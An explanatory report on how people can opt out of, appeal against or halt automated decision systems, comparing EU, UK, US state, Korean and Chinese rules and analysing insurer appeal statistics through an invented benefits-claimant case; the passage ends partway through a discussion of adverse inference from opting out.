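# Refusing, appealing and halting automated systems: how the channels work and what they need from institutions

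## What it means to refuse, appeal or halt an automated system

Organisations use software to decide who gets a loan, which applicants reach an interview, how much work a courier receives and whether a welfare payment continues. The software sometimes produces a score for an official to read and sometimes acts without human review. People affected by it can ask for a person to handle the matter instead, ask someone to review a decision, refuse to follow the system's instructions, or halt the system. Most of these channels existed before computers, when people appealed against officials' decisions and passengers pulled emergency cords to stop trains. Laws that apply the channels specifically to automated systems are newer, and several have only just taken effect or are about to.

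The deployer is the organisation that uses an automated system to act on people or make decisions about them, whether or not it built the system. An affected person is anyone the system acts on or makes decisions about, including workers who take its instructions and people who happen to be nearby.

### Before, after and during

The channels are easiest to tell apart by when they act. In an invented case, Ruth lives on unemployment benefit. Once a month the benefits office runs a fraud model, a program that compares the earnings claimants report with employers' payroll records and gives each claimant a score. If the score is above a set threshold, the office's system stops the payment. In March, a café where Ruth worked two shifts the previous autumn files her wages under the wrong month. Her score crosses the threshold, and the system stops her payment.

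An opt-out is a choice, made before a decision, to go through a process other than the automated one. To opt out, Ruth would have had to know that the model existed and ask, before the March run, for a caseworker to check her earnings by hand. An opt-out doesn't guarantee a correct result, since a caseworker could misread the same payroll entry. A fraud control office also has a reason to refuse opt-outs, because someone who was hiding wages would want one too.

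An appeal is a request that the office reconsider a decision it has made and, if necessary, change it. Ruth appeals by sending in her payslips. She hopes for human review, in which a person examines the case and has the power to change the outcome. But the office could run her appeal through the same model with the same wrong payroll entry, in which case she would have appealed without getting human review. Her rent is also due while she waits. A stay would suspend the decision's effect while the appeal is pending, so her payments would continue. Without a stay, she could receive an eviction notice in May, and winning the appeal in June would restore the missing money but not undo the notice.

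The remaining channels act while the system is running, and Ruth cannot reach them. On the morning of the run the system sends a caseworker, Tom, a list of 400 claimants and an instruction to post them all stop letters. Tom notices that forty of them worked for the same café chain. If he declines to post the letters, that is refusal at work, and his colleagues may carry on with their own lists. If somebody halts the run itself, they are using a stop control, a device or procedure that brings a running system to a safe halt. "Safe" needs some thought here. A halt that froze every payment in the region would hurt far more people than the model's mistake, so a sensible stop control would pay everyone last month's amount until someone had found the fault. (On some industrial sites everyone present has a standing right to halt dangerous work without asking permission, known as stop-work authority.)

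A successful appeal would correct one payment for Ruth, but the threshold and the bad payroll feed would still be in place next month. System-wide suspension means taking the model out of use for everyone. It usually requires more than one complaint and someone whose job is to read the complaints together.

### Who starts the process

An affected person starts a refusal, an appeal or a halt, even if others must complete it. Deployers start oversight themselves when they test a model before using it, sample its decisions or assign someone to watch it. Oversight can look identical from the outside, since the same reviewer may examine the same file. But the affected person cannot start it and will probably never learn whether it included their case.

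The EU's AI Act, the general European law on artificial intelligence, shows the difference. It requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to National Law Review, this means there must be a responsible person who can understand the system's output, assess it critically and, where appropriate, disregard or reverse it. That person works for the deployer, and the duty to have one does not by itself give Ruth a way to reach them. But oversight can catch errors that nobody complains about, including errors affecting people who never found out that a model had scored them.

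### The claimant, the worker and the bystander

Ruth is the person the decision is about. The channels open to her are notice (someone tells her that a system is in use), access to her data, an opt-out where one exists, an appeal, human review and perhaps a stay. She can't use the stop control, which is inside the office.

Tom is the worker who receives instructions from the system. He can refuse them, and he or his supervisor may have a stop control, but he cannot bring Ruth's appeal. If the office also uses software to score how quickly he clears his list, he is also subject to automated decisions. Most of the new employment laws protect workers in that second role. They restrict how a system may be used to discipline or dismiss workers, which is a separate issue from whether workers may refuse its instructions.

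Bystanders have the least power to refuse, appeal or halt an automated system. Ruth's flatmate, who cannot cover the whole rent alone, suffers from the decision but has no decision of her own to appeal. Data protection law offers bystanders little, because its rights belong to the person whose data an organisation processes, and its rule on automated decisions covers the person the decision concerns. Bystanders have more options with physical machines. A pedestrian boxed in by a delivery robot can press a stop button if the manufacturer put one on the outside, or ring a number painted on its side.

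### Article 22 of the GDPR

That rule is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has been enforceable since 25 May 2018, according to Clarip's *GDPR Article 22 (Full Text)*. The article's first paragraph, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a welfare payment surely qualifies as significant. It is harder to tell whether the decision is "solely" automated. It is if the payment system acts on the score alone, but not if Tom opens each file and can decide otherwise.

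According to a Mondaq comparison of European and American rules, the European guidance and some court decisions require meaningful human involvement. An official who merely clicks through 400 files in an hour would therefore not take those decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has also held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that an automatically generated score can qualify as a decision. That helps claimants whose fraud score settles the matter before any official opens the file.

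The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. The article's third paragraph, which Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces, sets out these requirements but does not mention decisions authorised by law. For those, the authorising law must lay down suitable safeguards, and the GDPR itself does not guarantee human intervention. A benefits office is most likely to rely on this exception, so Ruth would have to check her country's benefits legislation to find out whether anyone must hear her. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including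 profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, similarly says that safeguards "may include" human intervention.

Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest grounded in law, along with suitable safeguards. If Ruth's benefit were for a disability, this requirement could matter more to her than anything else in the article.

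It is unclear where Article 22 belongs in a classification by time. A "right not to be subject to" something sounds like an opt-out, which a person must know about and claim. But when a European data protection authority fined a company for automatically deactivating accounts on an online platform, it treated the practice as prohibited decision-making, National Law Review reported. On that reading, the article binds the deployer before any decision is made, and the affected person does not have to ask for anything. This is better for someone like Ruth, who did not know there was anything to opt out of.

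### The American Blueprint

One principle in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights sets out similar protections in broader terms. It says people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", judged by reasonable expectations in the context, and should not be worse off for doing so. They should also be able to reach a person who can promptly consider and fix the problem when a system fails, makes an error, or produces a result they want to contest.

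Parts of the Blueprint are more specific than anything in Article 22. For time-critical systems, including those that can withhold wages or impose an immediate financial penalty, the Blueprint called for human help immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. It also said that when a reviewer overrules the system, the new decision should be carried through every component and undo the consequences of the old one. For Ruth, that would mean the office removes the fraud marker from her file as well as restarting her payments. In one of the Blueprint's examples, which is close to her case, a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance wrongly flagged people whose files had slight discrepancies. They had wages withheld and tax returns seized, with no chance to explain themselves and no review by a person.

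The Blueprint set out expectations that others might build standards on, but it created no enforceable right. The text is now in the archive of the Biden White House, under a banner marking it as historical material "frozen in time". Later state laws include parts of the same idea, in narrower form and with more exceptions.

### The main laws and their dates

Britain inherited Article 22 and has now replaced it. The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, generally allows significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement. But the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) describes this as permission with safeguards, with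 stricter limits for decisions that use especially sensitive data. In Britain, Ruth would therefore have lost most of her claim to refuse an automated decision in advance. She would be better off than in the EU in one respect, because the four safeguards also cover decisions authorised by statute. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) keep the old safeguards for decisions taken before the changeover.

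*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The date in the table is for Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. High-risk systems already in use before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If Ruth's office installed a high-risk fraud model in 2026 and made no significant changes to its design, the duties might not apply for nearly four years.

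The Platform Work Directive concerns people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that it bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers. A directive needs national legislation to take full effect, and by the deadline only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had passed it, according to 444, a Hungarian news site drawing on EUobserver. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published work plans, and a few others already had laws covering parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch found that Germany had not published a draft by late November. The European Commission can now open infringement proceedings, which may end in fines but do not help a courier in Berlin whose account is closed this month.

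California's privacy rules come closest to a true opt-out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations* gave consumers rights to access and to opt out of businesses' use of automated decision-making technology, and DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025) sets out the staggered dates. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) notes that a business can avoid the opt-out in some cases by offering a qualifying human appeal, so the business may in effect choose which channel people get. The rules cover decisions in finance, housing, education, work and healthcare. National Law Review's list of covered decisions does not include public benefits, so the rules do not help Ruth.

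Colorado does list public benefits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people who suffer an adverse outcome a chance at human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It also applies when software materially influences a decision, so the case would stay within the act even if Tom conscientiously read every file, which would take it outside the GDPR. But the act excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and a fraud model stopped Ruth's money. She could argue that ending a payment is an eligibility decision whatever the software is called, but I don't think that argument is safe. It is also unclear whether a state agency is "a person doing business in Colorado", the act's definition of a deployer. Legal 500 reports a court order that bars the state's attorney general from acting on violations up to 14 days after a ruling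 on a forthcoming injunction motion, so the act may go unenforced for its first weeks or months.

California's SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the worker must receive a notice with a human contact and a way to request the data. The corroboration is oversight, since it happens whether or not the worker objects, while the notice gives the worker a way to act.

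| Law | What it provides | Applies from | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Right not to be subject to solely automated decisions; human intervention and contest under the contract and consent exceptions | 25 May 2018 | Clarip |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information, representations, human intervention and contest after a decision | 5 February 2026 | *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* |
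| EU Platform Work Directive | Explanation of automated management; no dismissal by algorithm | National laws due 2 December 2026; four states met the deadline | Human Rights Watch; 444 |
| California rules on automated decision-making technology | Notice, access and opt-out, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 | DLA Piper |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, correction of data and human review after an adverse outcome | Decisions from 1 January 2027 | Colorado General Assembly |
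| California SB 947 | Notice, human contact and data access for workers facing discipline or dismissal | 1 July 2027 | National Law Review |
| EU AI Act, Annex III duties | Human oversight by the deployer | 2 December 2027 | European Union |

### What the channels depend on

A right on this list can exist for years without getting anyone's money back. To use one, Ruth first needs a letter telling her that a model was involved, and a way to reach a person that doesn't require a smartphone, which she may not own. One Colorado unemployment system in the Blueprint's examples did require one. The person she reaches also needs the authority to override the system. The Blueprint describes a patient who was refused pain medication because hospital software had confused her history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system.

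The channels also need resources. Colorado's legislature made the attorney general the only enforcer of the new act's notice and review duties, and set aside $46,190 for the work in the first fiscal year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The last condition is protection for the people who use the channels. Tom has to believe that he will not lose his job for holding back 400 letters, and Ruth has to believe that the office will not take her appeal as a sign that she has something to hide.

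## Finding and reaching the channel

Before anyone reconsiders a decision, the person it concerns must learn that a system was involved, learn that they can object, work out what to object to, file in time, prove who they are, and keep going when the first reply sends them somewhere else. Scholars of public administration call this administrative burden, which includes both the time people spend finding and following a procedure and the stress it causes. People who give up halfway do not appear in the appeal statistics, so a deployer with a badly designed channel may conclude that few people have complaints.

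### Learning that a system was involved

Ruth's benefit stopped because a café had filed her wages under the wrong month. If the letter about it doesn't mention the fraud model, she will assume that a caseworker read her file, and she may use her one phone call to dispute a judgement that no caseworker made. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), a paper on software that applies legislation, gives three conditions for challenging an automated decision. The person must know that the decision was automated, have access to a procedure, and receive a decision that states its legal and factual grounds.

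The usual answer is a notice, and California has specified one in detail. Under the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) (the CPPA is the California Privacy Protection Agency), from January 2027 a business must notify people before it uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about them, such as whether to grant a loan or offer a job. The business must show the notice prominently, at or before the moment it collects the information it plans to process, and through the medium it mainly uses to deal with people. If it already holds the information for another purpose, the notice must come before the new processing. The notice must contain:

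- the specific purpose of the system (a phrase like "to make a significant decision" is too vague);
- the right to opt out and how to use it, or, if the business relies on an exception, instructions for a human appeal or the name of the other exception;
- the right to ask how the business used the system on the person, and how to ask;
- the ban on retaliation;
- a plain-language account of which kinds of personal information affect the output, what the output is, how the business uses it, and what happens instead to people who opt out.

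Businesses may put the last item behind a link. They may leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken their defences against fraud or security breaches or put someone in physical danger.

Suppose Ruth lives in California and applies to an online lender because she is short of rent. The rules on automated decisions cover the lender, though not her benefits office. She sees the notice on the second screen of the application, when nothing has gone wrong yet and she has little reason to read it. The lender refuses her a week later, and the rules do not require it to repeat the notice then. The gap can be much longer for workers. An employer that regularly uses software to allocate work may give one notice covering all of it, so a warehouse worker whose hours fall sharply in November may have last seen the notice on the day of hiring. Lenders and employers could easily repeat two sentences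 of the notice in the refusal or beside the new rota.

Some people will get no notice, because the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside the rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The business initially decides for itself whether its reviewers meet these conditions. An applicant who suspects they don't can send the CPPA a sworn complaint, but it must state the facts behind the alleged violation, and a person who never received a notice will know few of them.

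### Knowing that an objection is possible, and what to object to

A person can understand a system and still have nowhere to take a complaint. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which classifies the barriers to challenging algorithmic decisions, gives the example of a platform that tells a user when it removed their content but offers no appeal. In other cases, a channel exists but vague wording hides it. Schwartz and Brookman (2026), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, describe company privacy notices that tell readers only that they "may" have rights, depending on where they live. Readers cannot check whether they have these rights, because that can depend on the company's revenue or how many people's data it processes. Schwartz and Brookman want businesses to state plainly which residents have the rights.

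The person then needs grounds for contesting the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which means learning what to change to get a better result, such as paying down a debt, from contestability, which means having evidence that the decision was wrong or unfair. An explanation can help with recourse without providing any such evidence. If the benefits office told Ruth that her employer had reported more than she declared, that would accurately explain her score. She would still need to see the payroll entry itself, with the café's name and the month, to recognise wages from the previous autumn.

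California gives people part of this on request. A business must explain in plain language why it used the system on the person, how the system turned their information into an output, and what part the output played in the decision. The regulations call this "access", though *Reminder* (2026), a note from the law firm Taft, Stettinius & Hollister, suggests that "transparency" would be a better word. The exceptions for trade secrets and fraud defences apply here too. A business that used the system on someone more than four times in 12 months may reply with a summary of the outputs and the average parameters, which won't help a driver who wants to know about a decision made on a particular day.

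For an error like the café's, asking the business to correct the record may achieve more than asking it to explain the score. The business has to consider any documents the person sends. If the information came from elsewhere, the business must either name the source or tell the source to correct it. The CPPA also expects businesses to keep the next delivery of data from overwriting the correction, since otherwise Ruth could get the error fixed in June and lose her money again in July.

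### Forms, telephones and representatives

Businesses must offer at least two ways to opt out, and at least one must match how the business mainly deals with people. A business that deals with people online must provide an interactive form, and the notice must link to it under a title that names what the person is opting out of. A cookie banner doesn't count, because cookies concern how data is collected, not necessarily how it is used in decisions. Other acceptable methods include a toll-free number, an email address, and a paper form submitted in person or by mail. The business cannot require people to create an account to opt out, and it must give them a way to confirm that it has processed their request.

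None of this guarantees a telephone line or an in-person counter. An online lender could apparently comply with a web form and an email address, which is little use to someone who applied on a library computer with a friend's help. If a business requires people to telephone, the staff who answer must know how to process the request and be able to do it.

Notices must be easy to understand, readable on small screens and reasonably accessible to people with disabilities. Online notices must follow recognised standards such as the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which cover things like whether a page works with a screen reader. A business must also provide the notice in the languages it ordinarily uses for contracts and announcements in California. If a bank doesn't ordinarily use Hmong, a Hmong speaker whose grandson translated the application may get the notice only in English.

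Some people need someone else to file for them. An agent can submit an opt-out with the person's signed permission. The provisions on human appeals don't include a similar rule, even though an appeal takes more skill than an opt-out.

California's older privacy rights give some idea of how businesses treat such rules in practice. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, runs an app that has helped people submit more than 2 million data requests. Schwartz and Brookman report that businesses often respond to a complete emailed request by sending the person to a web form. Some refuse to correspond with the consumer's agent, and others send the agent updates that don't identify the consumer. Schwartz and Brookman propose that businesses honour requests sent through any method they advertise, and copy agents into the correspondence. Consumer Reports campaigns for stronger rules and gives no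 rate for most of these practices, so its examples are better evidence that the obstacles exist than of how common they are.

### Deadlines, identity checks and repeated requests

A filing deadline can pass while a letter is at the wrong address. An office can prevent most missed deadlines by counting from the day the letter arrives, printing the last filing date on it, and letting people file an objection first and send their evidence later.

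In California, a business must acknowledge an appeal or an access request within 10 business days and answer it within 45 calendar days, or 90 if it explains why it needs longer. The provisions on appeals set no deadline for the consumer, but a person who waits for the explanation before appealing could wait 180 days for a result if both replies take the maximum time. When people opt out late, the business has up to 15 business days to stop processing their information, and a lender may well have made its decision by then.

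Identity checks make sense when the reply would reveal personal information, since otherwise a stranger could ask for someone else's file. An opt-out reveals nothing, so California forbids businesses to verify identity for one. They may ask for a name, but not for a photograph of the person holding a driving licence. For an access request, they need a reasonably high degree of certainty, which may involve matching three pieces of information and obtaining a signed declaration under penalty of perjury. The verification rules also cover appeals but don't specify how certain a business must be, so it has some room to ask for a lot of proof.

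A similar ban already covers opt-outs from the sale of personal data, but many businesses ignore it. Consumer Reports audited 120 businesses subject to the law and found that 30 percent demanded email verification, according to Schwartz and Brookman. The audit did not cover automated decisions, for which the duties have not yet started, but many of the same companies will be building the new forms.

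Even then, a person may have to ask again. Some businesses accept only one privacy request at a time, so two requests can take six months. Several disclosed the inferences they had drawn about a person only after the person wrote back. Consumer Reports drafted follow-up letters for its members, and some of the letters worked, but few people would keep up such an exchange alone. The CPPA already treats broken links, unmonitored inboxes, duplicate forms and needless waiting periods as possible violations when they burden a request. If a business knows that its interface substantially impairs people's choices and does not fix it, the interface is a "dark pattern" even if nobody designed it to have that effect.

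The agency, also known as CalPrivacy, is considering whether to go further. CalPrivacy's *Reducing friction in the exercise of privacy rights* invited comments until 6 April 2026, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) listed the subject as due at a November meeting. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Prefer California Opt-Out Guidance Instead of Rules* reported that industry groups told the agency the existing rules were prescriptive enough. The Association of National Advertisers added that prescribed wording might infringe protections for commercial speech. That objection has some force against compulsory phrases, but it does not apply to a rule that links must work. The CPPA (2026) also planned a consumer education effort for autumn 2026 to help people with the first step, learning that the rights exist.

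### How many errors get corrected

The losses along the way multiply:

**share of wrong decisions corrected = P(noticed) × P(filed, if noticed) × P(changed, if filed)**

P stands for probability, and each probability is calculated over wrong decisions only. "Noticed" means that the person learned enough about the decision and the channel to be able to use it. Suppose the office wrongly stopped payment to all forty café workers on Tom's list. Thirty learn that they can appeal, twelve of those file, and nine of the twelve win, so 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.75, or 22.5%, of the wrong decisions are corrected. The office could truthfully announce that three quarters of appeals succeed, even though thirty-one of the forty workers never get their money back.

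Real figures for all three factors are rare. Some of the best come from American health insurance, because the government requires insurers to report appeals. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run health plans within Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. They often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, counted 4.1 million requests that insurers denied in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the denials (11.5%). Insurers overturned about 380,000 of these denials (80.7%), again in full or in part.

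Multiplying 11.5% by 80.7% gives 9.3%, so insurers reversed about 9% of their denials. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed, so nobody checked whether they were right. The 11.5% combines the first two factors of the formula because KFF has no separate figure for people who never realised they could appeal. Insurers use artificial intelligence to review only some requests, and the data do not separate those from requests that staff handled. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or deny using such technology.

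The 9% is a share of all denials, but the formula requires a share of wrong denials. The difference is large because the result depends on how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong. For simplicity, the table assumes that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right.

| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of wrong denials corrected |
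|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 million | 100% |
| 20% | 1.1 million | 34% |
| 50% | 2.2 million | 17% |
| 80.7% | 3.3 million | 11.5% |

The appealed cases are surely not a random sample of denials, though the last row treats them as one. Doctors have reason to appeal the cases they expect to win, which would make the overturn rate higher than the error rate among the rest. But a patient with a strong case may never appeal if their doctor is overworked. KFF adds that an insurer may reverse a denial only because the first request lacked a document, in which case the insurer could have been right to refuse that request. Nobody can therefore derive the error rate from the overturn rate without examining a sample of denials that people accepted.

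Figures from traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, hint that success rates depend heavily on which denials people choose to appeal. In 2022, patients or providers appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials and won 63.9% of the appeals. This is consistent with people choosing their strongest cases when they appeal rarely. However, hospital outpatient services do not fit this pattern, with 6.6% of denials appealed and 22.2% of those appeals successful, and the services also differ in other ways.

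Even with these doubts, the formula helps a deployer decide where to spend effort. If Medicare Advantage insurers overturned every appealed denial, the share of denials reversed would rise from 9.3% to 11.5%. Doubling the number of appeals would do more, provided that at least a fifth of the additional ones succeeded. (It would also double the reviewers' work, and a backlog could eat up the gain.)

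KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives lower overturn rates for 2025: 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal Marketplace for individual insurance. The drop from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage does not show that insurers became harder to persuade, because KFF built the two series differently. The 2024 series uses counts that Medicare Advantage insurers submit to the government. For 2025, KFF collected percentages from the websites of the largest insurers, covering 69% of Medicare Advantage members. The 2025 appeal figures cover only standard, non-urgent requests and exclude prescription drugs.

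KFF also weighted the 2025 percentages by each insurer's membership, which can shift the average considerably. Kaiser Permanente overturned only 40% of appealed denials in 2025. Its members and their doctors had appealed just 1.6% of its denials a year earlier, so Kaiser would barely affect an average that counted each appeal equally, but KFF's average weights it by its full membership. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they receive, so nobody can repeat the 9% calculation with the 2025 data.

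Automatic outside review may explain the gap between the three markets in 2025. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to review cases more carefully the first time.

### Why people do not appeal

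There is little direct evidence on why people don't appeal. KFF's data show how many denials went unappealed, but not what the patients knew or wanted. Some may have accepted a different treatment or agreed with the refusal. But the appeal rate in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health, and it seems unlikely that members' willingness to fight a denial explains the whole gap. Kaiser is unusual in that it generally runs its own hospitals, so some of the gap reflects how each insurer and its doctors work together. The rate across Medicare Advantage has also changed, rising from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024.

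Survey evidence on how hard it is to appeal is limited. In KFF polling, nearly seven in ten insured adults called prior authorization a burden in getting care, and in earlier research a quarter had difficulty understanding particular terms their insurer used. Neither question asked about appeals directly. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) argues that contesting an AI system takes legal, technical and organisational resources that many people lack. It recommends standard appeal templates and platforms for reporting harm. It also recommends joint action, such as class actions, because one person can rarely show that a system treats a whole group badly.

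Court cases don't reliably show which barrier stops most people. *Beyond Explanation* classifies the failures it found in litigation, but warns that people who never learn why a decision went against them may not sue. The first barrier could therefore be the most common and still hardly appear in court records.

### Using AI to file

Much of the burden consists of reading rules and writing letters, which language models do cheaply. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that AI explain government decisions to the people they affect and guide them through an appeal, including what evidence to gather and which deadlines to meet. For Ruth, such a tool could turn "discrepancy in reported earnings" into an instruction to find her October payslips. Caputo also warns that a model may invent a rule or a date, leaving the claimant who relies on it to bear the loss, and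 that advice on an individual case may count as practising law without a licence.

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) examined 135 letters that language models had written to insurers. It detected no invented clinical facts, but the letters consistently lacked six kinds of administrative element that real submissions need. If KFF is right that some denials come from missing documents, a fluent appeal letter without the paperwork could fail for the same reason as the original request. The letters in the study were requests for approval, not appeals, but a checklist from the insurer would help with both.

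Easier filing also changes what public bodies receive. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collected about 84 cases of public bodies receiving surges of submissions that officials or other observers attributed to AI. Nine concerned benefits and social protection, and ten were regulatory complaints. In 87% of the cases, the cause was legally sophisticated text that had become easy to produce, which people usually submitted by hand. One case involved AI-generated medical certificates in disability claims. Most cases were included because officials or experts had noticed something odd, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common flooding is. A surge may well include many people with good claims who previously could not have put them in writing. If an office responds with stricter identity checks and longer forms, it will make filing harder again for everyone,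 including people who have no AI to help them.

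## Opting out before an automated decision

When a loan applicant opts out of an online lender's scoring software, the lender still has to decide whether to lend her the money. Somebody must review her application and bank statements and answer before she needs the money. An opt-out therefore depends on a second process that makes decisions as good as the software's in comparable time. If the software answers in four minutes and an underwriter takes five weeks, applicants who need money soon will accept the software whatever they think of it.

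Poor quality is harder to notice than delay. An underwriter who handles forty files a year gets little practice and may refuse anything unusual. The second process can also repeat the error the person hoped to avoid, as it would if Ruth's caseworker relied on the café's payroll entry without asking for her payslips. A deployer can test for both problems by sending a sample of applications through both processes and comparing the decisions, the waiting times and, later, how many borrowers repaid.

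### California's opt-out and its exceptions

From January 2027, Californians can tell a business not to use automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about them. The law firm Taft, Stettinius & Hollister says this probably requires businesses to build a workable process that doesn't use the technology. The rules forbid businesses from retaliating against people who opt out but set no standard for how fast or accurate the alternative must be.

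Many organisations fall outside the rules. According to the employment law firm Littler, the rules apply to businesses that have revenue above $26.6 million or process large volumes of personal data, and non-profits are exempt. In a comment published by EPIC, a privacy organisation, a coalition objected that employers would decide for themselves whether the rules covered their software. Neither workers nor the agency could challenge that decision if the employer never had to tell anyone about the software. The coalition also complained that the proposed rules no longer covered the allocation of work to independent contractors, which would leave out many delivery drivers.

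The most important exception allows a business to offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out. Suppose Ruth's lender chooses this option. Its notice tells her that she may appeal, the software refuses her, and she sends her payslips to a reviewer who has the authority to overturn the refusal. She could not stop the software from deciding, and she has to wait for the reviewer while her rent is overdue. The lender needs reviewers only for applicants who appeal a refusal, so it never has to build a process for staff to decide an application from the start.

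An applicant who appeals has the advantage of knowing what went wrong before she has to act. But some people who would have ticked an opt-out box on the application form will not write an appeal after a refusal.

Employers and schools have further exceptions, which National Law Review describes as covering technology used solely to assess people for work or education, to allocate work or to set pay, provided it does not unlawfully discriminate. Because of the word "solely", an employer whose hiring software also does something else, such as looking for fake applicants, could arguably still owe people an opt-out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT) Regulations* summarised an earlier, stricter version, in which a similar exception depended on the business testing the technology and adopting safeguards.

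An employer that relies on one of these exceptions does not have to offer a human appeal either. If a CV-sorting program rejects a job applicant, the applicant may therefore have no way under these rules to appeal to a person.

| Situation in California | Opt-out required? | Human appeal required? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decision, no exception applies | Yes | No |
| Business relies on the appeal exception | No | Yes |
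| Software used solely to assess ability for hiring or admission | No | No |
| Software used solely to allocate work or set pay | No | No |

New York City's law on hiring software has a similar gap. Employers must tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but the implementing rules do not require them to provide one.

### Rights to refuse in Europe, Britain, Korea and China

In California, software may make the decision unless the person opts out. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reads Article 22 of the GDPR as an opt-out of quite general scope, which would give silence the same effect in Europe. The authority in the account-deactivation case instead treated the article as a prohibition, under which silence does not permit the automated decision. This difference no longer matters when a company relies on the contract or consent exception, because the software may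 then decide first and the person may ask for human intervention afterwards. A European borrower in that position has roughly the same recourse as a Californian under the appeal exception.

Under Britain's 2025 act, software may now generally decide first, and the act's four safeguards apply afterwards. An organisation cannot decide by software alone if it relies on the new legal ground of "recognised legitimate interests", a short list of purposes such as preventing crime. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, and so could change which decisions need the safeguards.

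South Korea's right to refuse, in Article 37-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act, took effect in March 2024. It covers decisions by fully automated systems that significantly affect a person's rights or duties. When someone refuses such a decision, the organisation must stop applying it or take a step such as having a person process the case again, unless it has a justifiable reason not to. Although the law calls this refusal, it works much like an appeal because the decision has already been made. The right does not apply if the decision rests on consent, a contract or a legal requirement, nor does it cover automatic decisions by administrative agencies, such as a benefits office.

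Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is broader on paper. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, they may demand an explanation and refuse to have the decision made solely by automated means. The article has no exception for contracts or consent. It also doesn't specify what the company must do after a refusal, so a lender could presumably decline to lend.

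### When refusal looks like a bad record

Even with a good second process, people may be afraid to opt out if they expect it to count against them. This is called adverse inference, where someone treats an opt-out or appeal as a sign that the person has something to hide. It can happen even when no one is hostile to people who refuse.

In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) explains the mechanism with an example from economics. A buyer cannot open a crate of oranges before it ships but knows it holds at most 100. Sellers may stay silent about the number but face stiff penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will announce it, because the buyer would pay less for a silent seller's crate. The buyer can then assume that a silent seller has at most 99, so the seller with 99 speaks up too. Economists call this process unraveling, and it continues down to the seller with a single orange.

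Peppet was concerned with personal information. Some American drivers let their insurer monitor their driving for a discount of up to 25%. Once most careful drivers have accepted, the insurer can treat a refusal as evidence of bad driving. An executive of a company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, expected everyone to join because opting out "puts more of a flag on you".

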